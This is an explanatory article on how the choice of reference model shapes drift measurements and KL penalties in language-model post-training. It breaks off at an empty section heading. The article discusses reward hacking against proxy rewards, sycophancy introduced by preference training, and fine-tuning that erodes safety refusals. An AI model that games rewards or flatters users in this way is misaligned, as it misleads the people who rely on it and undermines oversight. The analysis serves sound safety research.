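# Choosing the reference model when measuring how far an AI model has moved

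## What it means to say that a model has moved

Developers build a large language model in stages, and each stage changes how the model answers. To measure how much it has changed, they compare it with a reference model, usually a copy they saved earlier in training. Drift is the change from that reference model, so the same model can show a lot of drift or almost none, depending on which reference model they choose.

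Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, relies on such comparisons in at least three areas. When developers fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrower body of data), they often penalise it for diverging from a reference model. In model diffing, researchers compare two models to find what training changed. In machine unlearning, they try to remove the influence of particular training data, and they need to compare the result with another model to judge the removal.

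### The checkpoints a model passes through

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of general text. The resulting pretrained base model continues documents fluently, but *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, reports that it can do very little on command. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. Next, preference training raises the probability of answers that a person or another model rated above the alternatives; a common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). A model that has learned in this way to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests is called an instruct model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes those that receive a high reward more probable.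 Customers may fine-tune the finished model again for their own purposes. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at a given moment.

A real training sequence can contain several checkpoints that could be called "the base model". *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes six released checkpoints of one open model. The first was saved after pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens, the second after roughly 100 billion more tokens weighted towards science and reasoning, and the third after the context window was extended from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. The last three follow SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The first three all come before any training on instructions, but only the third is named "Base". Someone who compares a later checkpoint with "the base model" is therefore choosing among three checkpoints,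 perhaps without noticing.

The order of the training stages varies too. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a pipeline that runs reinforcement learning before DPO and ends with training on a charter of principles. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) warns that developers may merge, interleave or repeat the stages.

The choice of reference model matters because a change usually enters at one stage and then stays. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with what the user thinks) more than doubled at the DPO stage and persisted through reinforcement learning. Comparing the finished model with the SFT checkpoint shows this increase, but comparing it with the DPO checkpoint does not, because the increase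 had already happened by then.

### KL divergence and its two directions

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings of text. On this view, a model has moved when its probabilities have changed, even if its most likely answer is still the same.

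The usual measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over answers $y$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The formula averages, over answers drawn from $P$, the logarithm of how many times as probable each answer is under $P$ as under $Q$. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At one nat, answers drawn from $P$ are about 2.7 times as probable under $P$ as under $Q$, on a geometric average.

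Researchers average the divergences over a set of prompts. They cannot compute each divergence exactly, because it is a sum over infinitely many possible answers, so they estimate it from samples. Amini and colleagues point out that the simplest estimator is noisy and can even be negative, though the true value never is. A small published KL figure therefore deserves some caution. It also matters whether the figure is per token or per answer, because a steady 0.01 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over an answer of 300 tokens.

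KL divergence is not symmetric, because it is an average over the answers of whichever distribution comes first. Suppose a reference model gives a certain answer once in a million tries and, after training, the new model gives it in 10% of tries. KL(new ‖ reference) is then about 1.06 nats, because the new model often gives an answer that is extremely unlikely under the reference model. KL(reference ‖ new) is only about 0.11 nats, because the reference model's answers almost never include that one. If training instead reduces an answer's frequency from 10% to one in a million, the two values are swapped.

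KL(new ‖ reference) is sensitive to behaviour that training added, and KL(reference ‖ new) to behaviour that it removed. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, call the first the reverse KL and the second the anchored KL. They prefer the anchored order for ordinary fine-tuning, where the main worry is that a model will lose abilities it had. Reinforcement learning mostly uses the reverse order because training already draws its samples from the current model. Other papers, including *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026), use "forward" for the order that puts the fixed distribution first, which is the anchored order when the reference model stays fixed.

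### A prompt with three models

In a hypothetical example, each possible answer to one dangerous request is classed as safe or unsafe. The pretrained base model gives an unsafe answer 50% of the time. Safety training lowers that share to 5% in the instruct model. A customer then fine-tunes the instruct model on unrelated data, and the unsafe share rises to 40%.

Measured from the base model, the fine-tuned model has hardly moved:

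$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} + 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} \approx 0.02 \text{ nats.}$$

Measured from the instruct model, it has moved a long way:

$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.05} + 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.95} \approx 0.56 \text{ nats.}$$

| Models compared | KL(later ‖ earlier) | KL(earlier ‖ later) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct model and base model | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuned model and instruct model | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Fine-tuned model and base model | 0.02 | 0.02 |

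The customer's fine-tuning has removed most of the effect of the safety training. This loss is clear when the KL divergence is measured against the instruct model and nearly invisible when it is measured against the base model, and this holds for both directions of the divergence. Sorting answers into two classes can only lower a KL divergence, so the divergences between the full distributions may be larger than these figures. The base model is still a sensible reference for measuring the combined effect of all the later training, but a poor one for measuring what the customer's fine-tuning broke.

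The numbers above are invented, but the pattern is common. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data such as everyday instructions, code and school mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. The nine lightly fine-tuned versions whose refusals weakened complied with 34% to 59%. Across all 138 fine-tuned models, harmful compliance rose by ten percentage points or more in 84, but training on mathematics problems mostly left refusals unchanged.

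Why a model would move back towards its base is less settled. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity and attribute it to the amount of data used in each stage of training. Pretraining uses far more text than alignment does, and in their theory further training disturbs what a model learned in alignment much more than what it learned in pretraining. They also report experiments in which models that had gone through more alignment training reverted faster. The experiments are stronger evidence than the theory, which treats a model, in simplified form, as a program that compresses its training data. If further training does tend to push a model back towards its base, the resulting loss of alignment is hardest to measure when the base is the reference model.

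### Why the distances do not add up

In the example, the step from base to instruct is 0.49 nats and the step from instruct to the fine-tuned model is 0.56, yet the fine-tuned model is only 0.02 nats from the base. This distance is smaller than either step because fine-tuning moved the model most of the way back to the base.

With KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, a detour can be shorter than the direct route. Suppose fine-tuning raises the unsafe share from 5% to 20% at a halfway checkpoint, and then to 40% by the end. The divergence is about 0.14 nats for the first step and 0.10 for the second, or 0.24 in total, while comparing the final model directly with the starting model still gives 0.56.

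The reason is that KL divergence grows with the square of a small change. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, write the approximation as

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\theta+\delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F_\theta\,\delta,$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $\delta$ is a small change to those weights, and the matrix $F_\theta$, known as the Fisher information, records how strongly the model's outputs respond to each such change. Double the step and the divergence quadruples. Ten equal small steps in one direction, each measured from the checkpoint just before it, add up to ten units, whereas a single measurement from the start gives about a hundred. A developer who checks only each new version against the last can therefore approve a long series of tiny changes and end up far from where the series began.

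### Four choices behind any figure for drift

A statement about drift depends on the reference model, the distance measure, the inputs and how someone uses the result. The example varied only the reference model, but the other choices can change the conclusion just as much.

KL divergence compares outputs. Researchers can also compare activations, the numbers a model computes in its inner layers as it processes text, or compare the weights directly. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of output and activation measures, concludes that each kind of measure gives only a partial view.

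Even two measures of the same activations can give very different results. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, gave the same prompts to both models in 23 pairs of base and instruct models. Raju's own measure computes the distance between the activations for every pair of prompts in each model, then checks whether the two models rank those distances in the same order. Average drift was 25.1% by this measure and 12.9% by the widely used CKA (centred kernel alignment). For the Llama family, the figures were 34.0% and 6.5%. Raju interprets the larger figures as a sign that this measure is more sensitive than CKA. That may be right, but the two percentages are not in the same unit, and in Raju's own tests the measures predicted a loss of performance equally well.

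The result also depends on where in the text one measures. Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original chat model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe separated the two groups as well as before in every Llama version. At the last token before the answer begins, the versions with weakened refusals kept only 27% to 34% of the original separation. With the same models, requests and reference model, the distinction therefore seems intact at one position and about two thirds gone at the other.

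Comparing weights is convenient because it requires no prompts. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) reports the change in each weight matrix, and the largest changes are in the matrices that carry each layer's results back into the main stream of computation. But a weight change of a given size may alter the model's answers a lot or hardly at all, and the Fisher information in the formula above accounts for this.

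An average can hide where a model has changed. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a base model, token by token, with versions trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. It used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that cannot exceed about 0.69 nats. More than 83% of positions showed almost no difference under one training method, and more than 98% under another. Yet inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers progressively restored the gains in accuracy, so the few positions that had changed were the ones that mattered for accuracy.

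Distance also leaves out direction, so two models can be about equally far from the reference model even though one has improved and the other has got worse. Yuan and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-8B on translation in several ways. LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights, moved the model 0.11 nats from its starting point, which is the reference model here, and lowered its scores for translation from four test languages by 6.3 points. Training only the bottom four and top eight layers moved it 0.12 nats and raised the same scores by 3.3 points.

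The choice of inputs deserves as much attention as the choice of distance, but reports often pass over it. If one prompt in a thousand resembles the dangerous request in the example, and the models agree on all the others, the average divergence from the instruct model falls from 0.56 nats to about 0.0006. The average then hides the loss of safety training, even with the right reference model. Yuan and colleagues measured drift on general prompts, separate from the task they trained on, to catch side effects. The Qwen Pilot Team instead compared the base and trained models on answers the trained model had written, which shows how the base model would have to change to imitate it.

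A developer can use the distance as a penalty during training, as when reinforcement learning subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, or measure it afterwards without changing the model. A penalty has to be computed thousands of times, so each computation must be fast, which favours comparing outputs and using the reverse order of the KL divergence. Using the distance as a penalty also means it is no longer independent evidence of how far the model has moved. If training has held a model close to a certain reference model on certain prompts, a low divergence from that reference model on those prompts shows little more than that the penalty worked.

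### Fixed, moving and counterfactual references

A fixed reference is an earlier checkpoint that stays the same throughout the comparison. In the example, the base model and the instruct model are both fixed references, so deciding to use a fixed reference does not determine which checkpoint to use. In training from human feedback, the standard choice is the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*). Yuan and colleagues give a mathematical reason for fixing the reference model, which is that all measurements then share one origin and one scale, so quite different training methods can be compared. If distance is instead measured from the current model at each step, the scale changes during training.

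A moving reference changes while training runs. A developer may replace it outright with the current model from time to time, a reference reset, which sets the measured distance back to zero. Or it may trail behind. Zhang and Ba keep a running average of the weights,

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta,$$

with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. At $\eta = 0.99$ the reference model closes 1% of the gap to the current model at every update. A penalty against such a reference slows the model down without tying it to any particular place. In the example, a reset at the halfway checkpoint would leave the finished model 0.10 nats from its reference model and still 0.56 from the instruct model.

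A counterfactual reference is a model that would have existed under other training. It need not be a checkpoint from the model's own training, and often has to be trained specially. Unlearning research uses one when it compares a model with another that never trained on the unwanted data. The study of sycophancy in OLMo 3 used counterfactual references to look for a cause. Comparisons with earlier checkpoints had placed the jump in sycophancy at the DPO stage but could not show which data produced it, since that stage mixes several kinds. The study therefore repeated the stage from the same SFT checkpoint with different parts of the data. Training only on pairs of answers that another model had judged led to less sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs built by a rule of thumb about which model would write the better answer.

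Counterfactual references require extra training, and comparisons with them are noisy. Two runs on identical data produce different models because of random factors such as the order of the examples. Cao and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning with three random seeds, and rates of harmful compliance differed by a median of 5 percentage points and in one case by 26. The distance between models that differ only by chance is the noise floor. A gap between a model and its counterfactual reference has to exceed this floor to be attributed to the data.

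## A fixed reference model in reward-based fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) checkpoint. That checkpoint generates pairs of answers, people mark the better answer in each pair, and a separate network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model on those scores, minus a penalty for KL divergence from a fixed reference model. Researchers call this fixed model the reference policy because reinforcement learning treats a model as a "policy", or rule for choosing answers.

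### The objective and its optimum

For a single prompt, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ is the penalty strength. At $\beta = 0.5$, each nat of divergence costs half a unit of reward.

Both terms are averages over the new model's answers, so they combine into one:

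$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator on the right need not sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by its sum $Z$ turns it into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective now equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta\log Z$. Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero only between identical distributions, the best policy is $\pi^*$. It is the reference distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then renormalised.

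An answer with zero probability under the reference model therefore keeps zero probability, however high its reward. Language models almost never assign exactly zero, but very small probabilities have nearly the same effect. If the reference model gives an answer once in a million tries and $\beta$ is 0.5, the answer needs a reward about 6.9 units higher than the alternatives to reach a probability of one half.

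The fine-tuned model incurs no penalty for keeping the reference model's faults. When two answers have the same reward, the optimal model keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model, even if one answer is harmful and the reward model fails to score it lower. The penalty depends only on probabilities, so it is the same for an improvement as for an equally large change for the worse.

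Suppose that, for the dangerous request in the earlier example, a faulty reward is 1 higher for unsafe answers than for safe ones, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds of an unsafe answer then rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the reward is correct and is 1 higher for safe answers, the odds fall by the same factor.

| Reference model | Unsafe share in the reference | Optimum under the faulty reward | Optimum under the correct reward |
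|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 88% | 12% |
| Instruct model | 5% | 28% | 0.7% |

If the base model is the reference, moving from 50% unsafe to 88% gives a KL divergence of 0.33 nats, and so does moving from 50% to 12%. Under the faulty reward, each optimum is a similar distance from its own reference, 0.33 nats for the base model and 0.28 for the instruct model, although the base model's optimum is unsafe three times as often. A developer who watched only the KL divergence would think the two runs had moved about equally far.

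A stronger penalty can lower the unsafe share only as far as the reference model's own share. With the instruct model as the reference, raising $\beta$ to about 1.34 holds the unsafe share to 10%. With the base model as the reference, no value of $\beta$ brings it below 50%, because an infinitely strong penalty reproduces the base model. These figures are for the optimum of the objective. Actual training usually stops short of it, so a trained model's unsafe share may differ.

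### Why there is a penalty, and why the SFT checkpoint is the usual reference

One reason for the penalty is that reward models make mistakes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the language model close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. Far from those answers, a high score may be an error in the reward model, and reinforcement learning readily steers the language model toward such errors.

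A second reason for the penalty would apply even if the reward were perfect. Without a penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and cite less fluent and less varied text in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation as signs of it. Better exploration would not help, because the collapsed model is the one that maximises the unpenalised objective.

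They instead read the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence and the optimum is the posterior. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and $\beta$ is 1. The optimum is then the distribution of the reference model's own texts, given that they are inoffensive. Sampling from the reference model and discarding unacceptable texts is a cruder way to get a similar distribution. *Agentic Monte Carlo*, a 2026 paper on agents whose weights are inaccessible, still uses this equivalence and repeats the proof for an agent's whole course of action instead of a single text.

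The Bayesian reading explains the shape of the optimum well but helps less in choosing a reference model. Any model that assigns probabilities to text can serve as a prior, including a base model that answers half of all dangerous requests unsafely. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on settings such as the penalty strength.

The argument from reward accuracy favors the SFT checkpoint as the reference. In the standard pipeline, this checkpoint generated the answers that people compared, so the reward model should be most reliable on answers the checkpoint would plausibly give. The choice is also convenient because reinforcement learning starts from the same checkpoint, so the penalty starts at zero.

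The argument is weaker when other models wrote the answers being compared. UltraFeedback, a public dataset used in many of the experiments below, contains answers from four different models (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025, *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*). An SFT checkpoint that wrote none of them may not be close to the data at all. When the original SFT model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a model on the preferred answers and use it as the reference, which reduces the mismatch.

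Developers also commonly start from a small distilled model, meaning one trained to imitate a larger model. Cha and Cho (2025) argue in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* that a distilled model makes a poor reference, because distillation tends to preserve common behaviour and lose rare behaviour. If a desirable answer has almost disappeared, the model seldom produces it, so the reward model seldom scores it, and the penalty for producing it more often is huge. They propose aligning the larger model before distilling it.

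The tests used an artificial distribution with eight peaks and the SmolLM2 family of language models. In the artificial case, the larger model covered six peaks and the distilled one covered three or four. Models aligned after distillation ended with lower rewards and produced less of the target behaviour. This supports aligning before distilling, but the two orders differ in both the starting model and the reference model, so the experiments do not show how much of the harm comes from the penalty.

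### How DPO builds the reference into its loss

Direct preference optimization needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning, but it still needs a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues obtained it by solving the formula for the optimum for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

They then assume the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so the unknown $Z$ cancels. Writing $\Delta = \log\pi(y_w) - \log\pi(y_l)$ for how strongly a model favours the better answer, the loss for one pair is

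$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $\Delta_\theta$ belongs to the model in training and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ to the reference. Training therefore rewards the model for favouring the better answer more than the reference model does. It does not directly require the model to give the better answer the higher probability.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, show the consequence with $\beta = 1$, $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = -3$ and $\Delta_\theta = -1$. The model still gives the worse answer about 2.7 times the probability of the better one. But because $\Delta_\theta$ is 2 higher than $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, the weight that DPO puts on this pair has fallen to 0.119, from the 0.5 that every pair starts with when training begins from the reference model. If the loss ignored the reference,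 the weight would be 0.73.

They call this premature satisfaction, though it follows from the original objective. At the optimum, $\Delta$ equals $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. With $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = -3$ and $\beta = 1$, the better answer becomes more probable than the worse one only if its reward is more than 3 units higher. A developer who trusts the reference model may want its preferences to be hard to reverse, especially if some preference labels are wrong, but this is a disadvantage when the labels are right.

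Their remedy replaces $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with zero on pairs where the reference model favours the worse answer, and leaves DPO unchanged on the rest. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on instruction-following tests. The change affects a lot of the data, since even a reference model that had already gone through preference training favoured the worse answer in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs.

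DPO also enforces the penalty more loosely than reinforcement learning. Raheja and Pochhi note that its KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution, not during training. Reinforcement learning computes the penalty on answers the current model has written, whereas DPO computes its loss on a fixed set of pairs. A model can therefore drift on answers outside that set without directly affecting the loss.

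### Penalty strength and stronger references

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two SFT models of about 7 billion parameters, one from the Mistral family and one called Tulu 2, on some 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They scored the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 804 instructions with GPT-4's own answers, and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers. Each SFT model was first used as the reference for its own training.

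| Penalty strength β | Mistral score | Tulu 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate output |

The best values of $\beta$ were 5 to 10 times smaller than the 0.1 in the published recipes for these models. But Tulu 2 scored below its starting point at 0.01, one step below its best setting, and stopped producing usable text at 0.005.

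A weaker penalty also let the models correct more of the reference's mistakes. The Mistral model gave the better answer the higher probability in 49.5% of validation pairs at $\beta = 0.1$, 60.5% at 0.01, and 70.4% at 0.005, although the quality of its written answers had dropped by that point.

Part of the instability comes from a few tokens. With a weaker penalty, more tokens had probabilities very far from those under the reference model. Among frequent tokens, the one that ends an answer had the largest drop in probability, and answers grew longer. Liu and colleagues point out that limiting the divergence of whole answers does not prevent extreme changes at single tokens.

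They then trained the same two SFT models with a stronger reference model, either Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scores 20.55 on the same benchmark, or Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scores 34.40.

| Model in training | Own SFT checkpoint as reference | Mistral-v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Each figure is the best over several penalty strengths. The stronger references helped in two of four cases, and in one case the model scored lower than it had before DPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference must be compatible with the model being trained. Mistral and Mistral-v0.2 share a pretrained base model, while Tulu 2 and Llama 3 both come from the Llama line. Their suggestion fits the results, but there are only four combinations, and Tulu 2 and Llama 3 do not even use the same tokenizer.

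In the two successful cases, the best $\beta$ was 1, at least 50 times the best value when the reference was the model's own checkpoint. A penalty this strong partly trains the model to imitate the reference. The Mistral model finished at 20.25, close to its reference's 20.55, and much of its gain could come from imitation. The penalty in these runs also doesn't measure how far the model has moved from its start, because the reference is a different model from the one that training started with.

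*Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) deliberately uses the reference model as a teacher. Its method trains only on selected tokens, which the reference model helps choose. The paper therefore recommends a reference that is larger than the model being trained, or one of the same size that has already gone through DPO on the same data.

Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, came to nearly the opposite view. They trained a half-billion-parameter model with seven references of up to 14 billion parameters and concluded that the choice hardly mattered. They compare the reference to the zero in ridge regression, a statistical method that pulls its estimates towards zero to keep them stable. Statisticians don't use zero because they think it is the right answer, and the data mostly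 determine the estimates.

Wu and Echarghaoui trained on 5,000 pairs and counted how often the model then gave the better of two existing answers the higher probability per token, whereas Liu and colleagues scored answers that the models wrote. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the share of correctly ordered pairs kept rising while the written answers got worse, so the ordering of pairs is weak evidence that the choice of reference is harmless.

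The reference can also stay fixed while the penalty strength $\beta$ varies. Lee and colleagues argue that no single $\beta$ can suit every pair of answers. Their method extrapolates from the outputs of the current and reference models to estimate how a slightly stronger or weaker penalty would change the separation between the two answers. It then adjusts $\beta$ for that pair, without extra model runs. They report better results than most variants of DPO, including one that updates the reference during training.

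### Combining several references

A developer who cannot decide between reference models can penalise divergence from several at once, with a weight $\alpha_i$ for each and the weights summing to one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution. With the usual reverse order of the KL divergence, the penalties together act like a single penalty towards

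$$\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \propto \prod_i \pi_{\text{ref},i}(y)^{\alpha_i},$$

a weighted geometric mean of the references. If any one of them gives an answer zero probability, so does the mean. Only answers that every reference supports survive, so each reference in effect has a veto.

With the anchored order, which puts the reference first, the combined reference is the ordinary weighted average. It includes every answer that has nonzero probability under at least one reference. In the running example, weighting the base and instruct models equally gives an unsafe share of about 19% with the geometric mean and 27.5% with the average.

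The order of the divergence also matters at the next step. Under the faulty reward and $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum is about 63% unsafe with the geometric mean and about 70% unsafe with the average and the anchored penalty. Even with the instruct model as the only reference, about 55% of the optimum's answers are unsafe under the anchored penalty, compared with 28% under the reverse penalty, because the anchored penalty is less sensitive to behaviour that training adds.

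A veto could be useful when one reference is reliably safe, but it would also remove good answers that a weak reference lacks. So far, the evidence for combining references is poor. In Wu and Echarghaoui's experiments, DPO with a single reference beat every combination on one dataset and all but one on the other, for six of the seven references tested. Numerical errors caused some of the combined methods to fail outright on the second dataset. Wu and Echarghaoui suggest that several references may pull the model in conflicting directions.

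### Reward hacking relative to a reference

Developers often cite reward hacking as the reason for the penalty. The term means getting a high score from a flawed reward without doing what its designers wanted. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it in a way that itself depends on a reference model, which they call the base policy. (This need not be a pretrained base model, and in RLHF it is the SFT checkpoint.)

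Under their definition, a reward counts as a proxy for the true reward if the two are positively correlated over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy does. The correlation requirement rules out calling a reward "hacked" when it never had anything to do with the goal. The base policy's true reward is a natural threshold for harm, because if the optimised policy falls below it, the designer would have done better to leave the base policy alone.

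One example is a simulation in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. When the cars drive roughly as people do, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys. But a policy optimised for average speed learns to block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

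An invented example shows how the verdict depends on the base policy. It adds a third kind of answer to the dangerous request and again uses $\beta = 0.5$, with the instruct model as the reference during training.

| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward | Base model | Instruct model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe but useless | 0 | 0 | 20% | 35% | 5% |
| Safe and useful | 1 | 1 | 30% | 60% | 59% |
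| Unsafe | 2 | −1 | 50% | 5% | 36% |

Under the instruct model, the proxy and the true reward correlate at about 0.35, because most of the variation is between useless and useful answers. Training lowers the average true reward from 0.55 to 0.23, so this counts as reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

Under the base model, the correlation is about −0.65, so the reward does not qualify as a proxy. The trained model also has a higher average true reward than the base model, which averages −0.20. Neither condition for reward hacking holds, although the trained model and both reward functions are the same. If training made every answer unsafe, true reward would fall below that of the base model too, but this would still not meet the definition of reward hacking, because the reward is not a proxy under the base model.

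Laidlaw and colleagues choose base policies that resemble the behaviour the designers had in mind when they wrote the reward, or the behaviour that people judged, so the definition is not arbitrary. The argument for using the SFT checkpoint as the reference policy is similar. But the definition still depends on the base policy, so readers learn little from the claim that "no reward hacking occurred" unless they also know which base policy was used, and a weak one makes the claim easy to satisfy.

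The definition leads to a proven lower limit on the change in true reward. This limit rises with the gain in proxy reward and falls with the $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence from the base policy. The limit is tighter when the correlation is stronger, so a better proxy needs less of a penalty. The $\chi^2$ divergence grows much faster than KL when a policy does things that were very unlikely under the base policy, which is where a proxy is least trustworthy.

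In the test on language models, a larger reward model served as the true reward. The SFT checkpoint scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best $\chi^2$ penalty 16.94. Almost all the benefit here came from penalizing movement away from the SFT checkpoint, and using $\chi^2$ instead of KL added only 0.13.

The choice of what to compare in the penalty mattered more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the usual KL penalty compared the doses the two policies would give in the same state. The best policy trained this way scored −73,400 in true reward, slightly worse than the base policy's −72,600. Small differences in dose had added up to very different blood sugar levels. A $\chi^2$ penalty on the difference in the states and actions the policies actually reached gave a score of −47,600. The two kinds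 of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, but not for an agent that takes many actions.

The method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) depends even more on the reference. It trains for the worst case among all possible true rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy under the reference policy, instead of penalising distance. This protects against a bad outcome only if the actual true reward is in that set. In the example above, with the correlation set at 0.35, the true reward is in the set if the reference is the instruct model, but not if it is the base model.

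## Reference models that are updated, averaged or dropped

With a fixed reference model and a given penalty strength β, the objective has one optimum, and a model that has reached it gains nothing from more training. A developer who wants to move the model further can lower β, but many published methods instead change the reference model during training or drop the KL penalty.

Training with reference resets begins like training with a fixed reference. After a set number of steps, or when progress stalls, the developer makes the current model the new reference and continues training with the same kind of penalty. Each stretch of training between two resets is called a phase.

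The reference can be a running average of the model's past weights. It moves a little after every update, or every few updates, so it trails behind the model. Researchers call this an exponential moving average (EMA) because the influence of each past version shrinks exponentially with its age.

Without a KL penalty, only the reward steers the model. DAPO, a prominent method that drops the penalty, still limits how far one batch of answers can move each token's probability from its value under the model that generated the batch. Each batch comes from a newly updated model, so the limit slows change but doesn't keep the model close to any earlier checkpoint.

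All of these are in use. Huang, Jiang and colleagues group published recipes by what they do with the reference model in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), and most of the entries below follow this grouping. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues list GLM-4.5 as another recipe that has no penalty in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Zhang and Ba name the two earlier exponential moving average (EMA) methods, but Ackermann and colleagues test one of them, TR-DPO, in a form that uses resets.

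| Reference model | Recipes |
|---|---|
| Fixed | InstructGPT, Tulu 3, A*-PO, SPO |
| Reset to the current model | DeepSeek's reasoning models, NVIDIA's ProRL, Kimi K1.5 and K2 |
| Running average | TR-DPO, WARP, Zhang and Ba's EMA-PG |
| No KL penalty | DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Olmo 3, GLM-4.5 |

The Kimi models have no separate penalty term. Their loss compares the current model with the latest reference directly, which has a similar effect.

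### How small phases add up

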